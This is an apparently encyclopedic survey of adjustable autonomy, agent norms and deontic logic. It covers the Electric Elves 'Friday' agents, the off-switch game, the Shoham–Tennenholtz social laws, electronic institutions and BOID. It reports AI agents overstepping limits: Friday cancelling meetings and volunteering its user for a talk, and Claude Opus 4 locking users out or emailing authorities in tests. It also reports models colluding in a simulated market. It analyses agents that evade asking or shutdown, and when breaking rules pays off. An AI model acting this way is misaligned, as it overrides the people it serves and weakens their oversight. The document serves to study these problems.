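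Asking becomes better than doing nothing when p passes 0.4, and acting becomes better than asking when p passes 0.75. The program needs only these two thresholds to choose. The thresholds change with the circumstances. For example, an unwanted appointment window is more annoying when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should require a higher p before opening one. Users could set the thresholds directly or set the values that determine them.

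If a user ignored its question, LookOut waited for a time that depended on p, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. This was safe because the user could still open the calendar by hand and nobody else was affected. Horvitz's framework is still taught. In a 2026 lecture, Mutlu, a professor of interaction design, presented it as the foundation for systems that take the initiative. But its formula has no term for the harm an unanswered question does to other people.

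### Electric Elves

That drawback became hard to ignore in Electric Elves, a system that researchers at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute built to run their own office. Each user had an agent, called Friday, that tracked the user's location through workstations and handheld devices, some with satellite positioning. Friday told colleagues when its user would be late, rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch, and bid for its user in auctions that decided who would give the next research talk. The project began as a study of coordination among software agents. In *Electric Elves*, a retrospective on what went wrong, Tambe, Bowring and colleagues (2008) list adjustable autonomy, privacy and social norms among the problems they had not anticipated.

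The original design copied a successful meeting scheduler that learned its user's preferences. When a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen features of the situation and asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It learned two decision trees from the answers, each a branching series of tests that ends in a recommendation. One tree predicted the user's preferred action, and the other predicted whether the user would want to be asked.

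Early tests went well, but when the tree recommended asking the user, Friday waited indefinitely for an answer. Colleagues waited in a meeting room and heard nothing. The researchers therefore added a five-minute time-out, after which Friday acted on its own prediction.

The system then ran around the clock, and Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, reported four of its worst failures:

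- Milind Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director, because it had generalised too far from its training examples.
- David Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose.
- One Friday delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a talk that he did not want to give. It had again generalised from a few examples, and acted when the time-out expired.

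More training data might have corrected some of the bad predictions, although Scerri and colleagues thought it would take a very large amount. The time-out was a different kind of mistake, because it applied only to decisions that Friday had learned to leave to its user, and it let Friday make them after five minutes without a response. The repeated delays came from a learned rule that Friday applied correctly. Each delay looked reasonable by itself, but the rule didn't account for how much the whole series inconvenienced everybody else.

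### Buying time for an answer

Scerri and colleagues replaced the trees with what they called transfer-of-control strategies, which are sequences of steps planned in advance. In some steps the agent gives the decision to a person or takes it back. In others it changes the team's arrangements, for example by postponing a meeting, to make time for a better decision. The new agents could choose among many strategies, while the old design amounted to a single fixed one, "ask for five minutes, then act".

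To compare strategies, an agent needs to know how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely a reply is at each moment, and how much it costs the team to wait. Let H be the value of the person's decision, A the value of the agent's, p the chance that the person replies before the agent takes the decision back, and W the expected cost of waiting. Then, if H and A stay constant,

value of asking, then acting = p × H + (1 − p) × A − W.

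The full model adds up the same terms over every moment at which a reply might arrive.

Suppose that Friday's decision about a meeting is worth 6 and its user's is worth 10. The user replies in time with probability 0.7. Postponing the meeting costs 1 but removes the cost of waiting. If Friday postpones, asks, and acts only if it gets no reply, the expected value is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 − 1 = 7.8,

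compared with 6 for acting at once. Asking without postponing is worth 8.8 − W, so the postponement is worthwhile only if waiting would otherwise cost more than 1. In general, postponing and asking beats acting alone when p × (H − A) is greater than the cost of the delay. With these figures, that means a chance of reply above 25%.

Friday can use the same calculation to decide when to stop postponing. Suppose the user has not replied, and the chance of a reply during another delay is still 0.7. Postponing to ask again is worth 8.8 minus the harm done by the delay, and acting is worth 6, so Friday should postpone again only if the harm is less than 2.8. Scerri and colleagues assumed that each further delay annoys people more than the one before. If the harm from the second delay is 3, Friday should act. An agent that plans the whole sequence can also work out that one long delay does less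 harm than 50 short ones.

They proved that an agent should eventually take a decision back if the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the person's judgement over its own. They also proved that if this harm grows at a steady rate and the chance of a reply in the next minute never changes, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting indefinitely, because it faces the same comparison every minute. Finally, they proved that no single strategy or fixed number of delays is best in all situations.

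Meetings do not fit the steady case, because each extra minute that people are kept waiting does more harm than the one before. Reply times also varied widely. On average, users answered a question on their workstation in five minutes and one on a handheld device in an hour, but they took about two days to decide whether to give a talk. An agent that always waited five minutes would suit a user at a desk much better than a user who was travelling.

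Friday computed its strategy with a Markov decision process, a standard way to plan when outcomes are uncertain. The designer lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward. An algorithm then computes the best action in every state, taking later consequences into account. The model for one meeting had about 2,800 states, which recorded details such as the time, the user's location and any earlier postponements. The designers gave a fourth postponement an infinite penalty so that Friday would never choose it.

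### Nearly 700 meetings

About ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and their agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed or cancelled, and Friday usually made at least half of those changes without asking. The software chose the speaker in five of seven auctions for research talks. People chose in the other two, one of which involved a visitor. Users also often ordered lunch through Friday.

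None of the four failures recurred after the redesign. Friday still made mistakes, but Scerri and colleagues describe them as typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. This is encouraging evidence from real use, which few agent projects of the time had, but it is limited because the designers were among the users and nobody ran the old and new systems side by side. Some users began to arrive a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and postponed the meeting. Users also had less privacy, because Friday posted their whereabouts on a web page.

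The model gives some idea of why the fixed time-out had failed. Scerri and colleagues estimated the value of several strategies for different meetings:

| Situation | Act at once | Ask, then act | Ask, delay, then act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user away from the department | 14.8 | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user in the office | 14.6 | 30.74 | 30.65 |
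| Large meeting, user away from the department | 14.6 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

An agent gains a lot by asking a user who is nearby, but nothing by asking one who is away while a roomful of people waits. Asking and then waiting indefinitely scored between −277 and about −2 × 10¹⁷. The second figure is unrealistically large because the model assumes that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, but the ranking agrees with what happened when the original Friday agent waited without limit. The agents often postponed a meeting before asking about it, which the simple model did not predict.

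In another experiment, the researchers generated random teams of between 3 and 25 people and agents, with random response times and abilities. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When waiting did little harm, it was usually best to give the decision to the most capable member and let them keep it. When the harm from waiting grew quickly, the agent did best to give that member a brief chance to decide and then act itself. Strategies with more transfers were most useful between these two extremes.

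The least expected result was that Friday planned to consult its user most often when postponing a meeting would do a moderate amount of harm, because the right decision was then unclear. When postponing would do little harm, Friday could decide alone because a mistaken postponement mattered little. When postponing would do great harm, Friday could be confident that it should not postpone, so it again had no need to ask.

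Most of these plans changed little when the researchers slightly altered the weights they had chosen. Elsewhere in the range, small changes sometimes produced very different behaviour, especially changes to the value of a meeting held without the user. This is a practical weakness because somebody has to choose numbers for things like the annoyance of ten colleagues. The auctions needed a much simpler method because bids arrived in a similar pattern each time. The researchers could replace the whole decision process with three lines of code for "ask, then act", which closed the bidding at nearly the same times in a replay of past auctions.

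Scerri and colleagues also compared their model with an experiment by Goodrich and colleagues on robots whose operator neglected them for varying periods. Robots with more autonomy coped better with neglect, and the model produced curves of the same shape. Scerri and colleagues chose the model's settings to represent the experiment after it had taken place, so the match supports the model less than a successful prediction would.

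The model did show a limit in Horvitz's rule, which ignores the harm done by waiting. Taking that harm into account changes LookOut's choice between acting and asking. Scerri and colleagues attribute this omission to an assumption that the user will answer promptly. This is slightly unfair to Horvitz, whose program could withdraw if the user did not answer. If Friday did the same, people would be left waiting in a meeting room.

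### Limits that users could set

Some of Friday's users wanted guarantees, whatever the calculation recommended. Pynadath and Tambe (2001), in *Revisiting Asimov's First Law*, offered these in answer to Weld and Etzioni's "call to arms". Their system let people impose four types of constraint:

| Type | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | The agent's plan has no chance of leading there | A meeting moved to noon |
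| Forbidden action | The agent never takes that action in that state | Deciding without asking, five minutes before a meeting |
| Required state | The plan is certain to lead there eventually | A meeting whose attendees know if the user is coming |
| Required action | The agent is certain to take that action in that state eventually | Asking the user before a cancellation |

Real users imposed rules like the two forbidding ones, and the examples of required states and actions are invented.

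Like Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraints, users' constraints override the agent's goals. They also have to work when the agent cannot be sure what its actions will do. If a user forbids every action that Friday could take in some state, Friday can comply only by never entering that state. The algorithm therefore forbids the state, then any action that might lead there, even with a small probability, and continues backwards in this way. Pynadath and Tambe proved that their algorithm finds the best plan among those that obey all the constraints.

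Friday's extra power has drawbacks. Unlike Weld and Etzioni's planner, Friday cannot always stay within its constraints by doing nothing, because time still passes and people are still kept waiting. A user can also require something that another rule forbids. The guarantee covers only what the designers put in the model. If they gave an event a probability of zero and it happens anyway, Friday may end up in a state that its user ruled out.

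Scerri and colleagues tested ten constraints collected from all the users. Together these ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 states, which cut the time needed to compute a plan by 28%. But they still left a vast number of permissible plans, and no single user was willing or able to write all ten, so the constraints could not replace the calculation. Tambe returned to the subject with Schurr, Varakantham and colleagues in *Asimovian Multiagents*, which applied Asimov's laws to mixed teams of people and agents.

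### Deference and the off switch

Alignment researchers later studied a more dangerous version of the same decision, in which a person wants to switch the agent off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and colleagues tried to design an agent that would allow this without deceiving its programmers or manipulating them into leaving it on, but they did not find a complete solution.

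The next year *The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues, modelled the problem as a game. A robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true and stops the action when it is bad, deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to leave the off switch working, as long as it is unsure what the person wants and expects the person to choose well.

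Friday asked questions for much the same reason. It expected its user to know something it did not, such as whether the user intended to come to the meeting. In both models, the agent defers because it calculates that deferring will give a better result, so an error in the calculation, such as overrating its own decision, can stop it from asking when it should. In the earlier example, postponing and asking was worthwhile because 0.7 × (10 − 6) is more than 1. If Friday wrongly valued its own decision at 9, the gain from asking would be 0.7 × (10 − 9) = 0.7, which is less than 1, and it would act alone. Ryan Carey made a similar objection to the off-switch game in 2018, showing that a robot with a mistaken model of human preferences may ignore an order to shut down.

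The constraints that users placed on Friday come closer to corrigibility than the strategies do. A rule against deciding without asking holds even if Friday rates its own judgement very highly. An ordinary strategy would handle a shutdown order poorly, because it lets an agent take back a decision when a person is slow to respond, and people may well be slow when they are trying to understand an emergency.

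### When people approve almost everything

Friday's designers assumed that a user who replied would reply correctly. Experience with coding agents has since cast doubt on this. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users of Anthropic's coding agent approved 93% of its requests for permission. Many of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness. But a person who approves everything without reading it adds nothing to the agent's judgement, so H in the earlier formula is no higher than A, and every question wastes time. Anthropic responded with an automatic check that lets most actions through and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

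Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble, which is reasonable if they notice it in time. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people stopped it. Scerri and colleagues treated each decision separately, but had already warned that an agent that hands over many decisions at once is less likely to get a prompt answer to any of them.

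They also assumed that the agent shares the team's goals. Friday's reward rose when meetings went well and fell when people had to wait, and it gained nothing from making a decision itself. The agent in Omohundro's argument has a goal of its own that a person might obstruct. If such an agent values the outcome it prefers at 10 and the outcome its user would choose at 6, the strategy formula gives it no reason to ask. Requiring it to ask first, but letting it act if it gets no reply, would not help much. Asking would be worth p × 6 + (1 − p) × 10, where p is the probability that the user replies. This is highest when p is zero, so the agent would do best to ask when the user can't reply, such as while the user is asleep.

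## Norms and penalties in societies of agents

Around 1990, researchers at Stanford planned to put about 100 mobile robots in a new building, with members of the department each programming their own. Nobody could approve every move the robots made, and no single programmer could foresee every encounter between them. The robots could negotiate whenever two were about to collide, but they might then have to negotiate at every step. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, borrowed a better solution from road traffic. If every robot keeps to the right of the path, no two meet head-on and they don't need to negotiate.

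Researchers who studied groups of agents agreed that agents needed norms, or rules of conduct, but disagreed about whether agents should be able to break them.

### Traffic laws for robots

In Shoham and Tennenholtz's theory, a social law is a list of pairs (a, φ), each of which forbids the action a in every state that fits the description φ. The designer also chooses some "focal" states that agents may want to move between. A law is useful if it meets this condition:

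for any focal states s₁ and s₂, an agent in s₁ has a legal plan that is certain to take it to s₂, whatever the other agents do within the law.

A law against all movement would prevent collisions, but it would not be useful because no robot could get anywhere. Having no law usually fails too, since another robot might always be in the way.

Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out such laws for robots on a grid of n × n squares, which could represent the aisles of a warehouse. Robots receive destinations at random times, and two robots on the same square have collided. The simplest law, which works for robots that cannot sense one another, keeps every robot moving round one fixed circuit. The circuit goes up the right-hand column and then back and forth along the rows on the way down, covering every square. The robots all move at the same speed, so they never collide. But a robot whose destination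 is the square just behind it has to go almost all the way round, which takes 9,999 steps on a 100 × 100 grid.

A better law requires robots that can sense the squares next to them. Under this law, the floor has a coarser grid of one-way streets, with neighbouring streets running in opposite directions. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and in a tie the robot travelling along a column has priority. A robot may turn only a few times before it leaves the streets for the block that contains its destination. It must then wait there for a set time before going further.

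Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that this law prevents collisions and limits delays. If the number of robots on an n × n grid grows no faster than √n, a trip that would take t steps on an empty floor takes at most t + 2n steps, plus an amount that becomes negligible on large grids. On a 100 × 100 grid, a 100-step trip would therefore take up to roughly 300 steps. The delay would use little extra energy because a robot can switch off its motor while it waits. Each robot still plans its own errands and their order.

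Designers can drop the compulsory wait if the robots restart easily. If the first move after a stop takes 1.5 times as long as other moves, a trip takes about 1.5 times as long as it would on an empty floor. Shoham and Tennenholtz suggested that better acceleration might therefore be worth more than a sophisticated communication scheme.

They wrote these laws by hand, but also asked whether a computer could find a useful law from a description of the agents. The general problem is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed law quickly but may need an impractically long time to find one. Finding one is hard because an action may have a reliable effect only if the law forbids some other action, which an agent may need elsewhere. A slow method may be acceptable, since a designer has to solve the problem only once, before the agents start work.

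A fast method exists if the agents are simple enough. It is sufficient that an agent's state divides into a few parts, such as its location and the position of its arm, and that only a few laws affect each part. It is also sufficient that each state offers a limited number of choices, the number of focal states is fixed, and plans are short and always pass through the same states. If plans may be long or unpredictable, or the number of focal states may grow, the problem is NP-complete again.

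All these guarantees assume that every agent obeys. If one robot stops on the fixed circuit, the robot behind will run into it. Shoham and Tennenholtz left open how vulnerable such a society is to "rogue agents". Tennenholtz (1998) later acknowledged that when different people design the agents, following the law may be irrational for some agents.

### Regimentation and enforcement

In 1993 Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot proposed that law, computer systems and many organisations are "normative systems", in which norms govern how a set of agents interact. Logrippo (2007), in *Normative Systems*, quotes their definition but points out that "forbidden" usually has a different meaning in computing. A firewall that forbids messages from a certain address drops them. A law against theft leaves theft possible, so the legislator also has to decide what happens to thieves. Building a system so that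 nobody can break a norm is called regimentation. The alternative is enforcement, which leaves violations possible but gives agents a reason to avoid them.

*Ruling the Blocks World* (Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, 2009) treats one norm both ways. A robot arm can move a whole stack by lifting a block with others on top of it, but the designer has forbidden this. The arm would gain 1 from the forbidden move and 0 from the permitted move of taking the top block first.

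| Treatment of the norm | Value of forbidden move | Value of permitted move | What a self-interested arm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | Moves the stack |
| Regimentation | Move unavailable | 0 | Takes the top block |
| Enforcement | 0 | 1 | Takes the top block |

STRIPS already made it impossible to pick up a block with another on top of it, because its Pickup action required a clear block. Grossi and colleagues observe that regimenting the norm against doing so produces the standard blocks world.

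Regimentation is not always possible. No library computer can make a borrower bring a book back, so libraries fine people and refuse them further loans. Such penalties work only if they are large enough. If breaking a norm gains an agent g, the chance of detection is q and the penalty is f, then the penalty deters a self-interested agent only if

q × f > g.

If the gain is 1 and the library detects one violation in four, the penalty has to be more than 4.

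Somebody also has to impose the penalty. If the enforcer is another agent, it may let offenders off or punish the innocent, so it needs norms of its own and someone to enforce those. Grossi and colleagues showed that this regress stops only at a level where every norm is regimented or enforced automatically. Guido Boella and Leendert van der Torre had suggested having enforcers check one another instead, but this assumes that they do not cooperate.

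Armies have had to solve the same problem. Bench-Capon's *Analysing Norms with Transition Systems* discusses machine-gunners who may be tempted to run away. Their commanders can chain them to the guns, punish deserters, or instil a norm that makes the soldiers want to stay.

### The electronic fish market

Electronic institutions implemented both methods in working software. Pablo Noriega, Carles Sierra and colleagues at Spain's Artificial Intelligence Research Institute began in the 1990s with a model of the fish auction in the port of Blanes, where the auctioneer calls out falling prices until a buyer accepts one. Marc Esteva and others then built general tools, including an editor called ISLANDER for specifying institutions and a program called AMELI, presented in 2004, for running them.

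The specification lists the roles that agents can play, such as buyer or auctioneer, and divides the institution's business into scenes. Each scene has a protocol that determines who may say what at each point, and other rules determine which scene an agent may enter next. In the fish market, a buyer must go through admission before it can bid and must pay before it collects its fish.

Under AMELI, an outside agent never sends messages directly to the others. A program called a governor receives each message and passes it on only if the protocol allows an agent in that role to send it at that moment. If a buyer tries to bid after the sale has closed, the governor blocks the message. This check requires no knowledge of the buyer's design or goals. Weld and Etzioni's constraints, by contrast, were part of the planner and protected people only from agents that used it.

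The fish market also fined buyers that bid more than their credit allowed and expelled those that could not pay the fine.

This arrangement is limited because a governor can check only the messages that pass through it. It can block a late bid, but it cannot detect whether the buyers agreed beforehand to keep prices low or check that the fish is fresh.

### Agents that know the rules

The buyer in such a market may not know that there are rules, only that some of its messages fail. Cristiano Castelfranchi's simulated agents of 1995 could not break their norm about food, but in 1999 he, Frank Dignum, Catholijn Jonker and Jan Treur argued that agents should represent norms explicitly and that violating them intelligently can be useful. An agent that represents norms explicitly can learn the norms of a group it joins, tell others about them, and decide which to adopt.

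In the design for "deliberative normative agents", an adopted norm works as a goal about the agent's own reasoning. It can affect which goals the agent generates and selects, which plans it makes and which plan it carries out. For example, a cleaning robot that adopts a norm of quiet near lecture rooms may generate a new goal of slowing its motor, or drop the goal of vacuuming there in the morning. It may also plan a detour, or choose the quieter of two finished plans. The design specified where norms enter the agent's reasoning, but provided no method for weighing a norm against the agent's other goals.

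In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) proposed the very simple method of fixing the priorities in advance. BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires, and extends the belief-desire-intention model. Each component contains rules of the form "if A, then w". The agent starts with a set of observations and adds conclusions to it. A rule applies if A is in the set and nothing in the set contradicts w. The agent picks the applicable rule with the highest priority, adds w to the set and repeats the process. Conclusions stay in the set, so a rule applied early can block a later one.

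An agent's beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires can be put in 24 orders. Broersen and colleagues considered only the six that put beliefs first, because the others can produce wishful thinking. For example, an agent that wants a holiday but cannot get time off work might conclude that it will have the holiday anyway. They called an agent "social" if its obligations come before its desires, and "selfish" if the order is reversed. They called it "simple-minded", or stable, if its intentions come before both.

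One of their examples is about a trip to a conference. The agent intends to go and would like a good hotel, but it has an obligation to keep the cost down, and a secretary has already booked an expensive flight. These rules express the conflict:

- **Beliefs:** The flight is expensive. If the flight is expensive and the agent keeps the cost down, the hotel is cheap. If the flight is expensive and the hotel is good, the cost is too high.
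- **Intention:** Go to the conference.
- **Obligation:** If going to the conference, keep the cost down.
- **Desire:** Stay in a good hotel.

The agent reaches different conclusions under two of the six orders:

| Stage | Social: beliefs, intentions, obligations, desires | Selfish: beliefs, intentions, desires, obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The flight is expensive | The flight is expensive |
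| Intentions | Go to the conference | Go to the conference |
| Third component | Obligation: keep the cost down | Desire: stay in a good hotel |
| Back to beliefs | The hotel is cheap | The cost is too high |
| Last component | The desire for a good hotel is blocked | The obligation to keep the cost down is blocked |

Two agents with the same beliefs and desires can still resolve conflicts differently. *A Classification of Cognitive Agents* (Dastani and van der Torre, 2002) uses these differences to define types of agent. The scheme is easy to inspect but crude, because an agent that ranks every desire above every obligation will ignore a serious duty for a minor desire, such as a slightly better room.

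The "social" agent in the table can also be harder to control than its name suggests. The agent would treat an order to stop as an obligation, and an earlier intention overrides an obligation unless the agent reconsiders. Broersen and colleagues give the human example of a man who intends to go to the cinema and goes despite an obligation to visit his mother. A designer who wants the agent to stop can put obligations ahead of intentions, but then any new obligation, however minor, can disrupt the agent's plans.

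Fixed priorities between components also do not settle conflicts between two obligations. In an example Broersen and colleagues take from Frank Dignum and others, Al has promised one task to Bob and another to Chris but can do only one. If he lets Bob down, he also has a duty to tell him. The task may be trivial, but failing to tell Bob may cause severe damage, so Al should consider the consequences of each choice before making it. A fuller version of BOID therefore works out several complete sets of conclusions and then selects one. Broersen and colleagues listed ways to make the selection, including at random, but admitted that all had drawbacks.

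A social BOID agent will also act on a wicked obligation as readily as a good one, because it cannot judge the obligations people give it. Broersen (2020), in *How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)*, was still considering what an ethical version would be like almost two decades later.

### When disobedience is safer

Suppose a crate falls in the right-hand lane of a warehouse. A robot that cannot break the keep-right rule waits behind the crate indefinitely, while one that can break it drives round, on the side where oncoming robots expect the way to be clear. Whether the second robot is safer depends on how often such exceptions arise and how well it recognises them.

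Let x be the share of cases in which an agent ought to break the rule. The agent recognises such a case with probability d, and mistakes an ordinary case for an exception with probability e. Keeping the rule in an exceptional case does harm K, and breaking it in an ordinary case does harm B. The ability to break the rule reduces total harm if

x × d × K > (1 − x) × e × B.

If exceptions to a rule are 1% of cases, the agent recognises 90% of them, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, then the agent does less harm than one that always obeys only if e, the share of ordinary cases it mistakes for exceptions, is below about 0.9%. But if wrongly keeping the rule does 100 times as much harm as wrongly breaking it, the agent can misjudge up to about 90% of ordinary cases and still do less harm than one that always obeys.

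Hospitals illustrate both situations. Logrippo mentions a policy that keeps the accounting department out of patients' health histories. Accountants rarely need an exception, so the hospital can block them. A doctor locked out of a record in an emergency may lose the patient, so many hospitals let doctors override the lock. The system records each override, and the doctor may have to justify it later.

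Accountability of this kind works less well on an agent that weighs the penalty against what it would gain by breaking the norm. In 2012 Natasha Alechina, with Dastani and Logan, described "norm-aware" agents that consider their goals, norms and possible sanctions before choosing a plan, and may decide to break a norm and accept the sanction. Such an agent breaks a norm when it gains by doing so, which may have little to do with whether the norm is mistaken in that case. A larger penalty would deter justified violations as well as harmful ones.

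Another safeguard is to allow a doubtful action provisionally and undo it if the result is bad. Grossi and colleagues give the example of an arm that may slide a block out of the middle of a tower, but only if the rest of the tower stays in place. They compare this with Admiral Nelson, who defied orders and defeated the Spanish fleet, and would have faced a court martial had he lost. The comparison also shows the danger of judging by results. A court martial would not have restored any ships he lost, and a reckless gamble could go unpunished just because it succeeded.

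### Norms among language-model agents

Shoham and Tennenholtz wondered whether agents could arrive at a social law by trial and error, without a designer. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) showed that language models can, at least in a simple case. They repeatedly paired models at random and rewarded each pair for choosing the same name from a list. Each model remembered only its own recent encounters, yet whole populations settled on one name. A committed minority could then switch the population to another name. Because every model gains by matching in this game, the experiment does not show that models will keep a norm when they could gain by breaking it.

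*Institutional AI* (2026) tested ways to prevent collusion in a simulated market. Models acting for rival firms chose how much to produce, and could raise prices by jointly holding back output. With no rules against this, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. Adding a written prohibition to the models' instructions made no reliable difference. In a third version, a separate program penalised firms when it found evidence of coordination, following a public document that listed the legal states, the transitions between them and the sanctions. Severe collusion fell to 5.6% of runs. This supports enforcement over prohibition alone, though the designers knew in advance which offence to look for, and real colluders may leave less evidence.

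In 2025, Anthropic reported that in tests Claude Opus 4 sometimes locked users out of computer systems, or emailed journalists and the police, when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing and its instructions told it to act boldly. Anthropic warned that the model could do this by mistake if users gave it incomplete or misleading information. In the formula above, e may be low in ordinary use but rise sharply when somebody tries to deceive the agent. Blocking such emails would keep people from tricking the agent into sending false reports, but would also keep it from reporting real crimes.

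Some specialists in multi-agent systems, including Vicent Botti in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic: Are We Reinventing the Wheel?* (2025), think that developers of "agentic AI" are rediscovering the specialists' field. The same year, Emanuele La Malfa, Michael Wooldridge and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* that many systems of language models borrow the field's vocabulary without its principles, and lack properties such as real autonomy and social interaction. The market experiment partly supports the view that developers are repeating earlier work. Its list of legal states, transitions and sanctions resembles an electronic institution in many ways, and the program that applies the list performs some of a governor's functions.

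Symbolic-era researchers never had agents that could read a rule in ordinary English and apply it to a case its author had not described. Castelfranchi and his colleagues had to assume that somebody would supply norms in a formal language. A language model can often recognise a norm from a polite notice on a door, which removes much of the work that went into specifying institutions.

Later work on agents with explicit priorities includes *BOID* (Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, 2022), which presented a successor to BOID as part of a project to make explicit an agent's reasons for adopting and ranking its goals. Developers of language models also use rankings. OpenAI's published rules for its models, for example, place the company's instructions above developers' and developers' above users'. In BOID, a program applies the ranking every time, but developers have to test whether a language model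 follows its ranking in a new situation.

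## Ethical codes written in logic

Deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, is used to study what a moral code implies and whether its rules are consistent. A BOID agent's ranking of its obligations against its desires does not show either of these. The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright began modern deontic logic in 1951. In the 2000s several researchers tried to write moral codes for machines in logic, hoping that people could then prove how the machines would behave.

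### "It ought to be that"

Standard deontic logic adds an operator O to ordinary logic. O(P) means that it ought to be that P. An action is forbidden if it ought not to happen, and permissible if it is not forbidden. With ¬ for "not" and → for "if … then", the system has two characteristic principles:

- **O(P → Q) → (O(P) → O(Q)).** Obligations carry over to what they imply. If a robot ought to visit a patient, and it ought to be that it washes its hands if it visits, then it ought to wash its hands.
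- **O(P) → ¬O(¬P).** Obligations cannot conflict. If the robot ought to visit the patient, it is not also true that it ought to stay away.

Under a further rule, anything that can be proved by logic alone is obligatory. The usual interpretation is that O(P) is true if P holds in every ideal world, meaning every possible world where all is as it should be.

The first of these principles causes trouble for a program. "The agent backs up the file" implies "the agent backs up the file or deletes it", so an agent that ought to back up the file also ought to back it up or delete it. The second statement is true in every ideal world, because the agent backs up the file in all of them. But a program that treats every derived obligation as an instruction might delete the file to satisfy this one. The Danish philosopher Alf Ross pointed out the problem in 1941, with the example that someone who ought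 to post a letter therefore ought to post it or burn it.

### The deleted file

Roderick Chisholm found a worse problem in 1963. Suppose that an agent ought not to delete a certain file. If it doesn't delete the file, it ought not to send the owner a warning, which would be a false alarm. If it does delete the file, it ought to send one. The agent deletes the file. Let d stand for "the agent deletes the file" and w for "the agent sends a warning":

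| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(¬d) | The agent ought not to delete the file |
| 2 | O(¬d → ¬w) | It ought to be that if it does not delete the file, it sends no warning |
| 3 | d → O(w) | If it deletes the file, it ought to send a warning |
| 4 | d | It deletes the file |
| 5 | O(¬d) → O(¬w) | Line 2, because obligations carry over |
| 6 | O(¬w) | Lines 1 and 5 |
| 7 | O(w) | Lines 3 and 4 |
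| 8 | ¬O(¬w) | Line 7, because obligations cannot conflict |

Line 8 contradicts line 6, although the four English sentences are consistent. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so the agent could now prove that any action is permissible. If its only safeguard were a rule against acting without such a proof, the safeguard would stop working the first time the agent did something wrong.

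The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why quick repairs fail. Dropping the principle that obligations cannot conflict removes the contradiction, but the agent still ought to warn and ought not to warn, and under the remaining rules these two obligations imply that everything is both obligatory and forbidden. Rewriting line 3 as O(d → w) also restores consistency, but the new formula follows from line 1 alone, as does O(d → x) for any x, including the obligation that if the agent deletes the file, it deletes the backup too.

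More promising repairs extend the formal language. Carmo and Jones (2002) used a special operator for conditional obligations and separated ideal obligations from actual ones. The agent's ideal obligation is to keep the file and send no warning, but once it has irrevocably decided to delete the file, its actual obligation is to warn. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves it unclear which kind of obligation should guide action, and suggests that the two may be ordinary obligations in force at different times. Adding time to the logic seems the natural solution for an agent that deletes a file and then has to deal with the result, though some versions of the paradox involve no sequence of events.

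### What an agent can secure

Standard deontic logic doesn't mention agents. O(¬d) means that a deletion ought not to occur, but it doesn't specify who must prevent it. John Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) builds on a logic in which an agent "sees to it that" P if its choice guarantees P. Earlier logicians had mostly treated "the agent ought to do this" as "it ought to be that the agent does this". Horty's counterexample, which Bartha (2002) calls "completely convincing", is a $5 double-or-nothing bet on a coin toss. In the best possible future you bet and win, so it ought to be that you bet, but you have no obligation to do so.

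An agent that reasoned in the older way could lose a file. Suppose it can delete the file to free space, or keep it, while a colleague decides independently whether to make a copy:

| Action | Value if the colleague copies the file | Value if the colleague does not |
|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | 0 |
| Keep | 5 | 5 |

The best outcome involves deletion, so on the older view the agent ought to delete. Horty instead compares the actions by dominance. One action dominates another if it does at least as well whatever other agents do, and better in at least one case. The agent ought to see to it that P if every undominated action guarantees P. Here neither action dominates the other, so the agent has no duty to delete.

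But it has no duty to keep the file either. Horty's theory does not use probabilities, so deletion stays permissible even if the colleague hardly ever makes copies. McNamara makes a similar complaint in another review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*. In McNamara's example, someone has promised to attend a meeting and can get there only by driving. Another driver might run a red light and kill them, so driving does not dominate staying at home, and the theory implies that they need not go.

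McNamara also objects to the requirement that an action guarantee its outcome. Under this requirement, a person who fires a gun at someone and hits them did not "see to it" that the victim was hit if a gust of wind could have blown the bullet off course. He says this "smacks of getting away with murder". By the same reasoning, a robot whose code forbade it only to see to it that a patient dies could do something that would very probably kill the patient.

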